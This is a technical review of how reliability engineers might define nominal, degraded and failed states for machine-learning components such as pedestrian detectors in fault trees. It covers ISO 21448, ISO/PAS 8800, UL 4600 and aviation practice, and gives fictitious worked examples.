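# Defining degraded and partial failure states for machine-learning components

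## Why a learned model has no natural failure states

Reliability engineers describe a machine as a set of components, each of which is in one of a few reliability states, such as nominal, degraded or failed. If they know how often each component is in each state, they can calculate how often the whole machine will do something dangerous. The method was developed for valves, pumps and relays, and designers of cars and aircraft now want to extend it to machine-learning components, whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. A typical example is a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. Its accuracy varies continuously with the scene, even though nothing inside the network changes. An engineer who wants to call it "degraded" therefore has to decide where degradation begins, and researchers have proposed several competing ways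 to do so.

### What a fault tree needs

The need for defined states is greatest in a fault tree, a diagram that derives the probability of an unwanted outcome, the top event, from the probabilities of simpler events beneath it. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two basic kinds of gate for joining these events. The output of an AND gate occurs only if every input does. For example, a plant loses all its on-site direct-current power if both diesel generators and the battery fail. The output of an OR gate occurs if any input does, so a valve counts as "failed closed" whether the cause is a hardware failure, a human error or a test in progress. The analyst works down from the top event and stops at basic events, which have a probability and are not broken down further. If the tree has to produce a number,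 it makes sense to stop at component failures for which someone can obtain data.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) lists four forms that the probability of a basic event usually takes. The first is the chance that a component fails within some period, and the second is the chance that an event such as a fire occurs within some period. The third is unavailability, the chance that a component is out of service when the system needs it. The fourth is the probability of failure per demand, where a demand is one occasion on which the component must perform, such as when pressure passes a relief valve's limit and the valve must lift. For failure over a period, NASA multiplies the failure rate by the exposure time, which is accurate enough when the product is small. For example, a burst disk in one of the Space Shuttle's auxiliary power units has an external leakage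 rate of 0.0000255 per hour, so its probability of leaking over 217.5 hours is about 0.0055.

A valve's failure states are easy to define. The valve either works, opens only part of the way, or sticks shut. A technician can see which, and a stuck valve stays stuck until someone repairs it. Similarly, a temperature sensor reads accurately, drifts by a few degrees, or stops working. Vesely and colleagues say that every fault in a fault tree should specify what the undesirable state is and when it occurs, and an engineer can usually write down both for this kind of hardware.

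Vesely and colleagues acknowledge that partial failures, such as a valve opening partway, are hard to model because the possibilities form a continuum. They prefer to reason about complete failure, on which people agree more easily. But a half-open valve is at least in a lasting physical state, and the flow that the rest of the plant requires gives the engineer a reason to set the threshold at a particular opening.

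### A component that never breaks

The same handbook gives the example of a man driving to his office with broken windscreen wipers. They matter little in clear weather, delay him somewhat in light rain, and delay him more in heavy rain. The wipers are in the same failed state throughout, and only the consequences change with the weather. A pedestrian detector differs because the weather changes its performance even though no part has broken.

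Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a trained model that does not keep learning in use is a fixed mathematical function. The same input therefore always produces the same output, whether right or wrong. The model does not wear out, and repair in the ordinary sense has no meaning, because the network that missed a person last night is identical to the one that detected a person this morning.

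In reliability terms, such errors are systematic. A random failure comes from physical processes like corrosion or fatigue and affects one unit at an unpredictable time, while others from the same batch keep working. A systematic failure comes from the design, so every copy fails whenever the triggering circumstances arise. Engineers have traditionally handled the two differently. According to Pai, civil aviation sets numerical safety targets for hardware but requires software developers to follow a development process whose rigour matches the severity of what could go wrong. Pai adds that logic errors in conventional software are left out of the fault tree. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) describe the same split across industries. They write that using probabilities is long-established practice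 for random hardware failures, but that there is no practical way to determine them for new software.

Rigorous development processes alone do not help much with a learned model. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that established software methods suit the platforms on which a model trains and runs, but do poorly at preventing or detecting errors caused by the model's own limits, such as a shortage of suitable training data. For example, a program can execute perfectly even though its network was trained on too few examples of people with umbrellas.

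Kaindl and Kramer therefore propose to carry a classifier's error probability, along with a statistical bound on its error for new data, into the hazard analysis of the whole system. Pai does something close to this in an actual fault tree. His system warns a taxiing flight crew of restricted areas, using a network that detects No Entry signs, and he enters the network's insufficient performance as a basic event with a budget of 0.0002 per taxi operation. He calls this "a departure from the conventional practice". The licence for it is a definition of failure probability:

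P(failure) = Σₓ P(x) · e(x)

Here x runs over all possible inputs, P(x) is the probability that input x turns up in use, and e(x) is 1 if the model's output for x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The values of e(x) are fixed when training ends, so the only randomness is in which inputs turn up, as described by P(x).

Reliability engineers call the distribution P(x) the operational profile. The failure probability depends on both the model and this profile, so a failure probability quoted for a network is incomplete unless the developer also says where and when people will use the network.

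The obvious objection is that a formula cannot turn a systematic error into a random one. Pai concedes that recommended aviation practice admits only hardware failures as quantified basic events. He answers that fault-tree arithmetic works with any legitimate probability, and that he uses the tree to set a requirement for the network, which engineers must then verify by other means. That seems right as far as it goes, but the harder problem is practical. Burton argues that nobody can perfectly characterise the input distribution for something as complex as automated driving, so any measured failure rate is an approximation. Testers commonly count failures over a set of test inputs as though each were equally likely in use, so a test set with too few difficult night-time inputs will understate the failure rate. The true rate may also change over time.

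Researchers also define "failure" differently. Kaindl and Kramer call a wrong answer an error and reserve "failure" for the complete loss of the component's ability to do its job, while Pai treats every incorrect response as a failure. Pai's definition is more helpful here because under Kaindl and Kramer's, a detector that misses a pedestrian has not failed, so the dangerous event has no entry in the tree.

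### A pedestrian detector in three conditions

As an example with fictitious numbers, suppose a car with a pedestrian detector meets pedestrians in three conditions. The unit of counting is an encounter, the whole period in which the car must respond to one person.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss probability | Misses per 10,000 encounters | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 80% | 0.001 | 8 | 11% |
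| Dry night | 15% | 0.01 | 15 | 21% |
| Wet night | 5% | 0.1 | 50 | 68% |
| All | 100% | 0.0073 | 73 | 100% |

The average miss rate is 0.80 × 0.001 + 0.15 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0073. This doesn't match the rate in any of the three conditions, and is seven times too high for daylight and about fourteen times too low for a wet night. Wet nights make up only 5% of encounters but account for 68% of the misses. If the same car is used in a rainier place, where 20% of encounters are on wet nights, 20% on dry nights and 60% in daylight, the average triples to 0.0226 even though the network is identical.

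Even the numbers in the column of miss probabilities all depend on how the requirement is defined. Burton observes that a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" means little until someone has specified what characteristics make a pedestrian, at what distance and behind how much obstruction the system must detect one, and how many consecutive misclassifications the system can tolerate before it acts unsafely.

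Using the average miss rate of 0.0073 might be adequate in a fault tree with a single detector, but it causes errors at an AND gate. Suppose the system also has a radar that misses 1% of pedestrians in dry conditions and 5% on wet nights, for an average of 0.012 (these figures are also fictitious). Multiplying the two averages gives about 88 joint misses per million encounters. Working condition by condition, and assuming that the two sensors miss independently within each, gives 273. The first result is too low because both sensors are bad on the same nights. Vesely and colleagues warn that the definition of the events under an AND gate must include dependencies of this sort, and separate states are one way to include them.

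Kaindl and Kramer suggest an analogy with hardware, which has different probabilities of failure at different temperatures. The analogy is useful for assigning a separate failure rate to each operating condition, as an engineer can for a hot pump and a cold one. It describes the physical cause of failure less well, because heat affects the pump itself, whereas rain at night does not affect the network.

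### The vocabulary of partial failure

Engineers already have terms for systems that keep operating in a reduced form. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) surveys the automotive literature, finds overlapping and sometimes contradictory definitions, and proposes a consistent set. These definitions are based on the distinction between a system's functionality (what it does) and its performance (how well it does it). Nominal performance is the performance expected of a system without faults. A safe state is any state in which the system poses no unreasonable risk.

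A system is fail-operational under a given combination of faults if it still provides its specified function at nominal performance or better and remains in a safe state. It is fail-degraded if it stays safe and still provides the function, but below nominal performance. The standard example is a car engine's limp-home mode, which lets the driver finish a trip at reduced speed. A system is fail-safe if it gives up the function and moves to a well-defined condition to stay safe, and fail-unsafe if it cannot stay safe.

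The labels depend on whether they describe a component or the whole system. Stolte and colleagues describe an electronic steering system with two motors, one of which is fail-safe because it stops applying torque when a fault occurs. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the torque the specification requires, and fail-degraded if it can supply less but still enough to drive safely.

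The taxonomy's labels do not transfer directly to the pedestrian detector. Each label describes behaviour in the presence of particular faults, which Stolte and colleagues assume to be discrete and distinguishable. They also presume that designers have already taken full account of technological limitations. On a wet night the detector misses one pedestrian in ten without having any fault. The cause is the kind of limitation that the taxonomy sets aside, and safety standards have a separate vocabulary for it. The separation of function from performance still applies, so a degraded state of a learned component is one in which it delivers its function, but worse than specified. Which conditions count as degraded then depends on the specification. Only wet nights count with a limit of 0.02 misses per encounter, but lowering the limit to 0.005 adds dry nights.

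### Five tests for a set of states

Pai divides the malfunction of his sign detector into two mutually exclusive states: confirming a sign that is not there and failing to confirm one that is. Both are types of error, and neither describes a detector that is performing worse than usual. An analyst who wants a state for degraded performance has to define it, and the way fault trees use events suggests five tests for that definition.

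- The states should be exhaustive, so that every demand falls into one of them. If the example leaves out fog, misses in fog disappear from the total.
- They should be exclusive. With overlapping states called "night" and "rain", a wet night enters the sum twice.
- Someone must be able to recognise them. An analyst needs to do so in recorded data in order to count failures, and the system needs to do so during use if it is to slow down or hand over control.
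- Demands within one state should carry similar risk. If the figure of 0.1 for wet nights is a blend of 0.05 on lit streets and 0.3 on unlit ones, it holds only while the mixture of streets stays the same.
- The division should be relevant to consequences. Splitting dawn from dusk is wasted effort if the detector and the car behave alike in both, whereas a miss at walking pace and a miss at 80 km/h deserve separate treatment.

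The tests conflict with each other. Because the model is deterministic, each input has an error indicator of exactly 0 or 1, so a perfectly uniform division always exists, with all the inputs the model gets right in one state and all those it gets wrong in the other. This division is also exhaustive and exclusive. But nobody can tell which state an image belongs to when it arrives, and a system that could tell would not need the model. Any usable set of states therefore gives up some uniformity so that an engineer or a sensor can recognise each state.

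There are four main ways of making that exchange. Division by measured accuracy counts the component as degraded when its score on a dataset falls below a chosen value. Division by confidence uses an estimate, from the model or a device attached to it, of the chance that the current output is right. Division by operating conditions assigns a failure probability to each combination of conditions, such as road type, weather and light, as in the pedestrian example. Division by consequence starts from what the whole vehicle does next, whether it brakes in time, brakes late or hits someone, and works back to the detector.

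## How safety standards describe a model that works but not well enough

Safety standards for cars mostly do not divide a model's performance into states. Under ISO 21448, the main standard for dangers that arise without a fault, an engineer starts from something the system does badly and works out which conditions make it dangerous. For example, an engineer can record that a pedestrian detector misses people in dark clothing on wet, unlit roads without first deciding how many misses make the detector "degraded".

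### Danger without a fault

Carmakers already had a standard for malfunctioning electronics, ISO 26262, which assumes that a function is safe as long as it behaves as intended. ISO (2022) published ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, for functions for which this assumption does not hold. A car may perceive its surroundings wrongly, or its algorithms may handle variations in sensor input poorly, even though every part works. ISO notes that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. It accepts that one could interpret them as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need their own countermeasures.

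A hazard can go almost unnoticed under the older standard. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that allows hands-off driving only on motorways and uses a perception module to identify which road it is on. When the module mistakes a similar road close to a motorway for the motorway itself, the system offers hands-off driving where it cannot steer reliably.

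Under ISO 26262, engineers rate such a hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily people can control it. Abbaspour and colleagues rate the injuries as severe but probably survivable, the situation as uncommon, and the hazard as normally controllable. That combination falls below the lowest of the standard's four integrity levels, so only ordinary quality management applies. Their assessment under ISO 21448 uses only severity and controllability. Both are above zero, so the developer must assess the remaining risk. They assume this risk is too high without calculating it, so the example is evidence of a gap between the two standards but provides little evidence of how dangerous the gap is.

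### From low sun to a collision

ISO 21448 uses the term functional insufficiency for two kinds of shortcoming. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in what the developers specified, such as an uncommon road sign they left out. A performance insufficiency (definition 3.22) is a "limitation of the technical capability contributing to a hazardous behaviour" when one or more triggering conditions activate it. Examples include limited computing performance and a sensor's limited range. The definition also covers limits that prevent a system from handling foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention.

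A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates the system's reaction. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The performance insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake.

The full chain is easier to follow with a camera in low sun, as a pedestrian steps into the road:

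1. The low sun is the triggering condition. Its glare washes out much of the image.
2. The glare activates a performance insufficiency in the detector, which cannot pick out people at such low contrast.
3. The detector reports an empty road. ISO calls the inadequate output of one element an output insufficiency.
4. No other sensor compensates, and the car keeps its speed. This is hazardous behaviour, which belongs to the vehicle as a whole.
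5. Because someone is in the car's path, the hazard becomes a hazardous event.
6. Harm follows if nobody gains control of the event in time.

*STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an error model for automated driving based on the same chain, also gives a missed detection as its example of an output error.

Whether the camera's weakness is enough to cause hazardous behaviour depends on the rest of the car. ISO calls the weakness a single-point functional insufficiency if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour, and a multiple-point one if it does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements. In a fault tree, the first would feed an OR gate and the second an AND gate. The warning about AND gates from the pedestrian example applies here too, because one triggering condition can activate several insufficiencies at once, as rain at night did for the camera and the radar.

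The chain can also include the driver. ISO describes a highway assistant that the driver has to supervise, with a second camera to check that the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if, at the same time, the driver is inattentive, one condition makes the car follow a wrong trajectory, and another stops the second camera from noticing the inattention.

The low-sun chain can be written as a product of conditional probabilities:

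P(harm) = P(T) · P(O | T) · P(B | T, O) · P(H | T, O, B)

Here T is the triggering condition, O the output insufficiency, B the hazardous behaviour and H the harm. Suppose, with fictitious numbers, that a car meets 2% of its pedestrians in low sun and the detector misses 5% of those. The other sensors fail to compensate for 10% of the misses, and 30% of these cases end in a collision. The product is 0.00003, or 30 collisions per million encounters. The triggering condition marks off a group of encounters with their own miss probability, as a degraded state would in a fault tree.

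But a list of triggering conditions is a poor substitute for a set of states. The conditions can overlap, so an engineer who adds the risk from low sun to the risk from wet roads counts sunny evenings after rain twice. Engineers also never know whether the list is complete. ISO says that performance insufficiencies may be unknown, and devotes a clause of the standard to evaluating unknown scenarios.

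This approach also needs thresholds. Someone has to decide how low the sun must be to count as a triggering condition, and ISO acknowledges that such conditions can build up gradually. A limitation counts as a performance insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with misuse, and ISO calls it "potential" until someone establishes that link. A detector that overlooks people on a distant pavement may therefore have no performance insufficiency, however poor its score. The most important threshold applies to the vehicle's behaviour rather than the model's accuracy, and ISO allows developers to define it with physical parameters. In the road-sign example, the car brakes "at X g for Y seconds", with both values left open.

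### Falling back without a failure

ISO 21448 defines 34 terms, but a degraded state is not one of them. It defines intended behaviour as what the developer regards as nominal, given the inherent limits of the components and technology. A developer who knows that cameras perform poorly in glare could therefore describe a poor detection rate in glare as nominal rather than degraded.

The nearest equivalent is the fallback, in which the driver or the automation takes over the driving or brings the car to a minimal risk condition, such as a stop at the roadside. ISO allows a fallback to be triggered by a failure, the detection of a functional insufficiency, or the detection of potentially hazardous behaviour. A car may therefore slow down and stop because ice covers a sensor or because it is leaving the conditions it was designed for, even though every component works. ISO compares the minimal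 risk condition to the safe state of ISO 26262, and both terms describe the state of the vehicle rather than that of the model inside it.

This definition requires an insufficiency to be detected, whereas a failure only has to occur. In practice the car must detect failures too, but a broken camera is often easy to detect because it sends no image. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the rest of the car receives the same output as it would for an empty road. The fallback therefore helps with glare only if something other than the detector's output reveals the glare. This is the previous section's test that someone must be able to recognise a state.

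### Requirements for the model itself

ISO 21448 describes the effects of a weak model in detail but gives less detail on the causes. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both car standards to AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which has less standing than a full International Standard. It has its own cause-and-effect chain, which runs from classes of root cause to errors classified by their safety impact. *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (Mickle and Nelson, 2025) lists three root causes of a model's insufficiencies: the data, the model's design and the specification of its requirements. For the camera in low sun, the root cause might be a training set with too few images of glare. Burton describes a similar chain but adds a post-processing step that can prevent, detect or compensate for the model's errors before they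 reach the rest of the car.

Classifying errors by safety impact can give different weight to errors that count equally in a dataset score. Drawing a box a few pixels too wide around a pedestrian and missing the pedestrian entirely are both errors, but only the miss is likely to affect braking.

ISO/PAS 8800 has one clause on restricting the occurrence of output insufficiencies and another on metrics, measurements and threshold design, but it sets no universal performance level. ISO explains that AI has too many applications, and is changing too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. Developers instead build a safety argument for their own project, using both quantitative targets and qualitative arguments.

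Mickle and Nelson show how to turn a target into requirements that engineers can test. Their original requirement is that the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian twice in a row should be below one in a million per hour of driving. They note that the probability of a machine-learning error may not be computable because the input space is too complex. Developers therefore require instead that the network complete a stated number of driving hours without such a double miss, and that the pedestrians in the evidence be sufficiently diverse.

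If double misses occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours of testing is e^(−λT). For λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, this chance falls to 5% only after about three million hours, which would take a fleet of 1,000 cars about four months of driving day and night. The result would hold only for conditions like those of the test. The requirement also sets the boundary of acceptable performance at two misses in a row, so it places no limit on isolated misses.

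#### A worked example with stop signs

In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) derives requirements for a network that detects stop signs. Engineers first decide how many signs the network may miss per 1,000 miles, though the example gives no number. They divide this by the number of signs the car is expected to pass in that distance to get the permissible probability of missing any one sign. They then consider how many video frames show each sign, how many detections the car needs before it acts, and how much distance it needs to stop comfortably. From these they conclude that the network must detect stop signs correctly in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Two more requirements limit false detections and errors in a sign's position.

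Hawkins then combines all three requirements into one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well its boxes fit. Because strength in one respect can offset weakness in another, Hawkins also requires developers to show that a network that reaches 0.90 meets the three original requirements.

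It clearly explains how to derive a threshold for the model from one for the vehicle, but the frame-based requirement is weaker than it looks. A network that misses 5% of the frames of every stop sign would meet it, and the car would probably stop every time. But if all signs appear in the same number of frames, the requirement would also allow a network to miss one sign in twenty completely, and the car would drive past those signs.

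The same example contains something close to a degraded state. According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to tell the team responsible for the surrounding system if the model meets its requirements in only part of its input space. They must also list the known insufficiencies and the inputs these affect. In a test with simulated haze, the chosen network kept its score of 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5. An engineer could treat heavier haze as a degraded state whose boundary follows from a requirement on the car.

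This depends on having a top-level requirement that engineers can break down. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already turned the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that they have not done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself and a user stands ready to take over. Hawkins's derivation has a smaller version of the same problem because its starting number is missing.

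#### A degraded mode with numbers

Abbaspour and colleagues include a named degraded mode in their motorway module example. The module calculates its confidence that the car is inside its permitted domain. If this confidence falls below 0.80 at any instant, the system must request a safe state within 100 milliseconds by alerting the driver and slowing down. If the combined confidence from the sensors stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds, the car must enter a "Degraded Safe Mode" with a lower maximum speed.

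These figures are a proof of concept, and they do not fit together well. If both thresholds apply to the same score, the car will request the safe state before it can enter the degraded mode. The module must also be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five outputs per second, ten hours contain 180,000 outputs, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 of them to be wrong. Either the 99% requirement is redundant or a "false classification" is something longer than a single output.

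Their method for correcting such figures is more useful. Developers test the system, estimate its rate of undesired events and compare it with a target, such as one per million kilometres. If the rate is too high, they tighten the requirements, perhaps by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85, and test again. They repeat this until the whole car is safe enough, so the same model could have a different threshold in another car.

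#### Revisions under way

These documents are likely to change. ISO lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision, the latter since 10 February 2026. It plans to turn ISO/PAS 8800 into a series of full International Standards, beginning with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. The provisional scopes of these newly registered projects refer to risk from "AI errors", whereas the 2024 specification lists output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors separately. The change may only shorten the wording, but it could also alter what counts as an insufficiency. Work on a separate technical report, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began in June 2026, and the report may eventually provide more worked thresholds.

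### UL 4600 and aviation

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, addresses degraded operation more explicitly. Developers must assemble a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The argument must cover normal operation, degraded modes and the limits of perception. The standard sets no pass mark for a detector. Developers instead use safety performance indicators, measurements with thresholds that test whether a claim in the safety case still holds. For example, a developer might claim that a detector misses fewer than 1% of pedestrians at night and then monitor the miss rate on the road. A rate of 2% would show that the claim is false.

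Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition on a large aeroplane to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, specifies how rigorously a program must be developed but does not assign it a failure rate. The convention that Pai departed from with his sign detector comes from this standard. One reason for omitting a failure rate is that software errors are systematic. Another is that testing cannot demonstrate such small probabilities, since the calculation used above for double misses would require about three billion failure-free hours.

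The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has made some progress towards quantifying the performance of learned models. Under its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, applicants define performance metrics for the model, connect them with the system's safety assessment, and provide bounds on how much worse the model may perform on new data than in development. A safety engineer needs such a bound to turn a test score into a probability, but the bound is valid only for new data from the same distribution as the development data. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aerospace standards, have a joint project, ARP6983/ED-324, on the development process for aerospace products that use machine learning.

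| | Is there a degraded state? | Is a number required? | Who sets the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | No defined state; an insufficiency and its triggering condition | The criterion for acceptable risk may be quantitative or qualitative | The developer, for each vehicle function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Known insufficiencies, listed with the inputs they affect | Quantitative targets alongside qualitative arguments | The developer, starting from vehicle-level requirements |
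| UL 4600 | Degraded modes of the vehicle | Indicators need thresholds, but their values are open | The developer, who defends them in the safety case |
| Aviation | None for software under DO-178C | Yes for the system, no for conventional software; EASA's guidance adds metrics for models | The regulator for the system, the applicant for the model |

The main disagreement is about who sets the initial risk criterion. An aircraft maker receives it from the regulator but has little established guidance on how to derive requirements for a neural network from it. Carmakers have a worked method for deriving the network's requirements from the vehicle's, but they choose the criterion themselves. ISO suggests basing it on traffic statistics, as one accident per X kilometres, or comparing the system's effect with something drivers already handle, such as a gust of side wind. Two carmakers could therefore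 both follow ISO 21448, choose different criteria and set different thresholds for the same detector. If a fault-tree analyst then compared their failure probabilities, the differences would partly reflect the carmakers' choice of risk criteria.

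## States defined by bands of measured performance

An engineer can tell that a pump delivering 60% of its rated flow is degraded by reading the flow from a gauge and comparing it with what the plant needs. The most direct way to define similar states for a learned component is to treat its accuracy like the pump's flow. Engineers choose a score, divide its range into bands such as nominal, degraded and failed, and estimate how often the component is in each band. Developers already calculate such scores in testing, and an existing requirement, such as Hawkins's minimum score of 0.90 for the stop-sign network, can serve as a boundary between bands. Bands automatically pass two of the five tests for a set of states because every score falls into exactly one band.

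### From a score to a set of states

The first step is to choose the metric. Recall, the share of pedestrians present that the detector reports, is a natural choice for a pedestrian detector. Mean average precision is less suitable because it also falls when the detector reports people who are not there, and those errors cause unnecessary braking rather than collisions with pedestrians.

Engineers then have to decide what to average over. The flow through a pump has a value at every moment, but a detector's recall on one pedestrian in one image can only be 1 or 0, because it either reports the person or does not. A recall of 0.95 describes a group of inputs, which may be a window, such as the last ten minutes of driving, or a population, such as all the wet nights in a test set. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception components, similarly represents driving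 as a sequence of snapshots and identifies a crash caused by misperception from the snapshots that led up to it.

The length of the measurement window can affect which state a component appears to be in. Suppose a detector has a steady recall of 0.95 and its errors are independent. In a window of 20 pedestrians, it has a 36% chance of detecting them all and an 8% chance of scoring 0.85 or less, so it may appear to change state even though its underlying performance is steady. A longer window reduces this noise, but an average over an hour can hide five minutes of very poor detection in heavy rain.

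The third step is to set the cut points, ideally from a requirement on the vehicle. For example, with fictitious numbers, the detector might be nominal at a recall of 0.98 or more, degraded from 0.90 up to 0.98, and failed below 0.90. Engineers then score many windows of representative driving and count how often each band occurs. The overall miss probability is:

P(miss) = Σ_b P(b) · P(miss | b)

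Here b runs over the bands, and P(b) is the share of pedestrians that the car meets while the detector is in band b. This can differ from the share of driving time spent in that band, since a car may drive for an hour in heavy rain and meet almost no pedestrians.

Suppose the shares are 90%, 8% and 2%. The band limits show only that the overall miss probability is between 0.4% and 4.6%, so engineers also need the average miss rate within each band. If these averages are 0.5%, 5% and 20%, the overall probability is 1.25%.

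The last step is to describe how the detector moves between bands. A Markov model does this with a set of states and a rate for each transition. Suppose one detector alternates between 20 hours in the nominal band and one hour in the degraded band, while another alternates between two hours and six minutes. Both are degraded 4.8% of the time, so they look identical in a fault tree that uses only the probability of being degraded. But if a car slows down whenever its detector is degraded, a car with the second detector slows down ten times as often.

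### Measures of degradation in dynamic fault trees

An ordinary fault tree does not represent the order in which parts fail, so it cannot show whether a system degraded before it failed. Dynamic fault trees add gates for the order of events and for spare parts that take over. In *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019) worked with BMW to compare designs for automated cars using these trees. In some designs, a full-featured path through the system normally plans the car's trajectory, and a simpler safety path takes over if the full-featured one fails. The car counts as degraded while the safety path is in control.

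Their software converts each tree into a Markov model and calculates several measures of degradation. The table shows the results for two designs over a 10,000-hour lifetime. The first runs the safety path on two processors, and the second runs it on one processor with stronger error detection.

| Measure | Two processors | One processor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Probability of failure or degradation | 5.2% | 5.2% |
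| Probability of failure without prior degradation | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Probability of degrading, then failing within an hour | 0.000000043 | 0.00000027 |
| Mean time from degradation to failure | 230,000 hours | 21,000 hours |
| Figure for the worst degraded state | 0.29 | 0.74 |

Ghadhab and colleagues define the last measure as the reliability of the worst degraded state, but its figures are probably failure probabilities, because the design with the higher figure fails sooner after degrading. The figures must also cover the full 10,000 hours, because the assumed failure rates are far too low to produce them in one hour.

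In the first design, about 4.2% of cars degrade before any failure, but nearly all failures occur in cars that never degraded. Limiting degraded driving to one hour would therefore barely improve the car's overall reliability. In the earlier pedestrian example, by contrast, 89% of misses happen in a degraded state if both night conditions count as degraded.

All the inputs to these calculations are assumptions. Ghadhab and colleagues give each sensor a failure rate of one per ten million hours and warn that their rates may not reflect reality. They also assume that functions such as perception have no systematic faults, so a detector that misses people in the rain would never put this model into its degraded state. Engineers could apply the same measures to accuracy bands, but because a broken processor stays broken in this model, they would have to add transitions back to the nominal state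 for when the rain stops and the detector recovers.

### A performance index for a lane-keeping robot

Khound, Mohammed and colleagues (2023) measured how a learned component's performance changes when its input gets worse. In *Performance Index Modeling from Fault Injection Analysis for an Autonomous Lane-Keeping System*, they used a small robot car whose neural network steers it between two lane markings. They added five faults to the camera images: blur, rain, a cracked lens, speckle noise and uncorrected colour distortion. Each fault had slight, medium and extreme versions.

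They measured the effect in two ways. In the open-loop test, they gave the network recorded images with and without each fault and calculated the root mean square difference between its steering commands. In the closed-loop test, they let the robot drive and calculated how far its path deviated from a fault-free run. They divided each result by the largest in its group, so that the worst case scored 1, and combined the two:

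index = [b · open + (1 − b) · closed] / largest combined value

The weight b was 0.75, which favours the open-loop test. Khound and colleagues would ideally favour the closed-loop test, but they could estimate the robot's path only from motion sensors whose errors build up quickly, so each closed-loop score comes from a single run of about six seconds.

The choice of the weight b makes a large difference to the combined index. Slight colour distortion scored 0.99 in the open-loop test, close to the worst result, but only 0.17 in the closed-loop test, the best result. Its combined index is about 0.89 with b at 0.75 and about 0.39 with b at 0.25. An engineer could therefore call the same robot close to failed or only mildly degraded, depending on whether they consider steering commands or the path more important.

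More severe faults did not always produce worse scores either. In the open-loop test, medium rain scored 0.58 and extreme rain 0.50, while a slight crack scored worse than a medium one. Fault severity is therefore a poor substitute for a performance band.

Khound and colleagues set no cut points for the index and do not estimate how often each fault occurs, so a fault tree cannot use the results yet. The scale also depends on the worst fault in the set, so adding a more damaging one would lower every other score. The open-loop test compares the network's output with its own fault-free output instead of the correct steering angle. A network that always steered slightly too far left would therefore get a perfect score as long as the faults did not alter its commands.

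### Several states in Markov and Bayesian models

Markov models can include both how often perception fails and how long each failure lasts. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Popov, Strigini and colleagues divide driving into eight states according to whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 metres per second, and whether it must brake for a hazard. Within each braking state, the car may have detected the hazard on time, overlooked it, or detected it late, which is close to a degraded state.

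The transition rates between the eight driving states come from recordings of human drivers. The recordings contain 2,870 cases in which a car travelling fast between intersections began to brake, but only two in which a fast car began to brake within an intersection without first changing speed category. Popov and colleagues estimate the rate of this second transition at 1,800 per hour, but a 95% confidence interval based on two cases would run from about 220 to 5,000 per hour.

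They set the duration of an overlooked hazard with a parameter from their earlier work, which explains how to estimate such values from a public driving dataset. For fast driving between intersections, this parameter is a rate of 4,500 per hour, so the hazard stays overlooked for 0.8 seconds on average before the car either detects it late or has an accident.

They also assume that the times between transitions follow an exponential distribution, so the chance of leaving a state in the next tenth of a second doesn't depend on how long the car has been in it. The assumption is doubtful for an overlooked pedestrian, who appears larger and becomes easier to detect as the car approaches.

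Markov models grow quickly as each component is given more states. In *Overall Markov diagram design and simulation example for scalable safety analysis* (2023), Häring, Mopuru and colleagues model two cameras, two radars, two lidars (laser scanners) and two satellite-positioning receivers, each either operational or failed. This gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations. They suggest adding a degraded state for each sensor, which would raise the number to 3⁸ = 6,561. Their failure rates are sample values, and the model leaves out the environment, so it does not measure how rain affects perception.

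A Bayesian network, which links variables through conditional probabilities, can include the environment more easily. Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, models object detection under four kinds of weather and four levels of occlusion (how much of an object is hidden). The network still treats failure to detect an object as a yes-or-no event, so it doesn't divide the detector's performance into levels.

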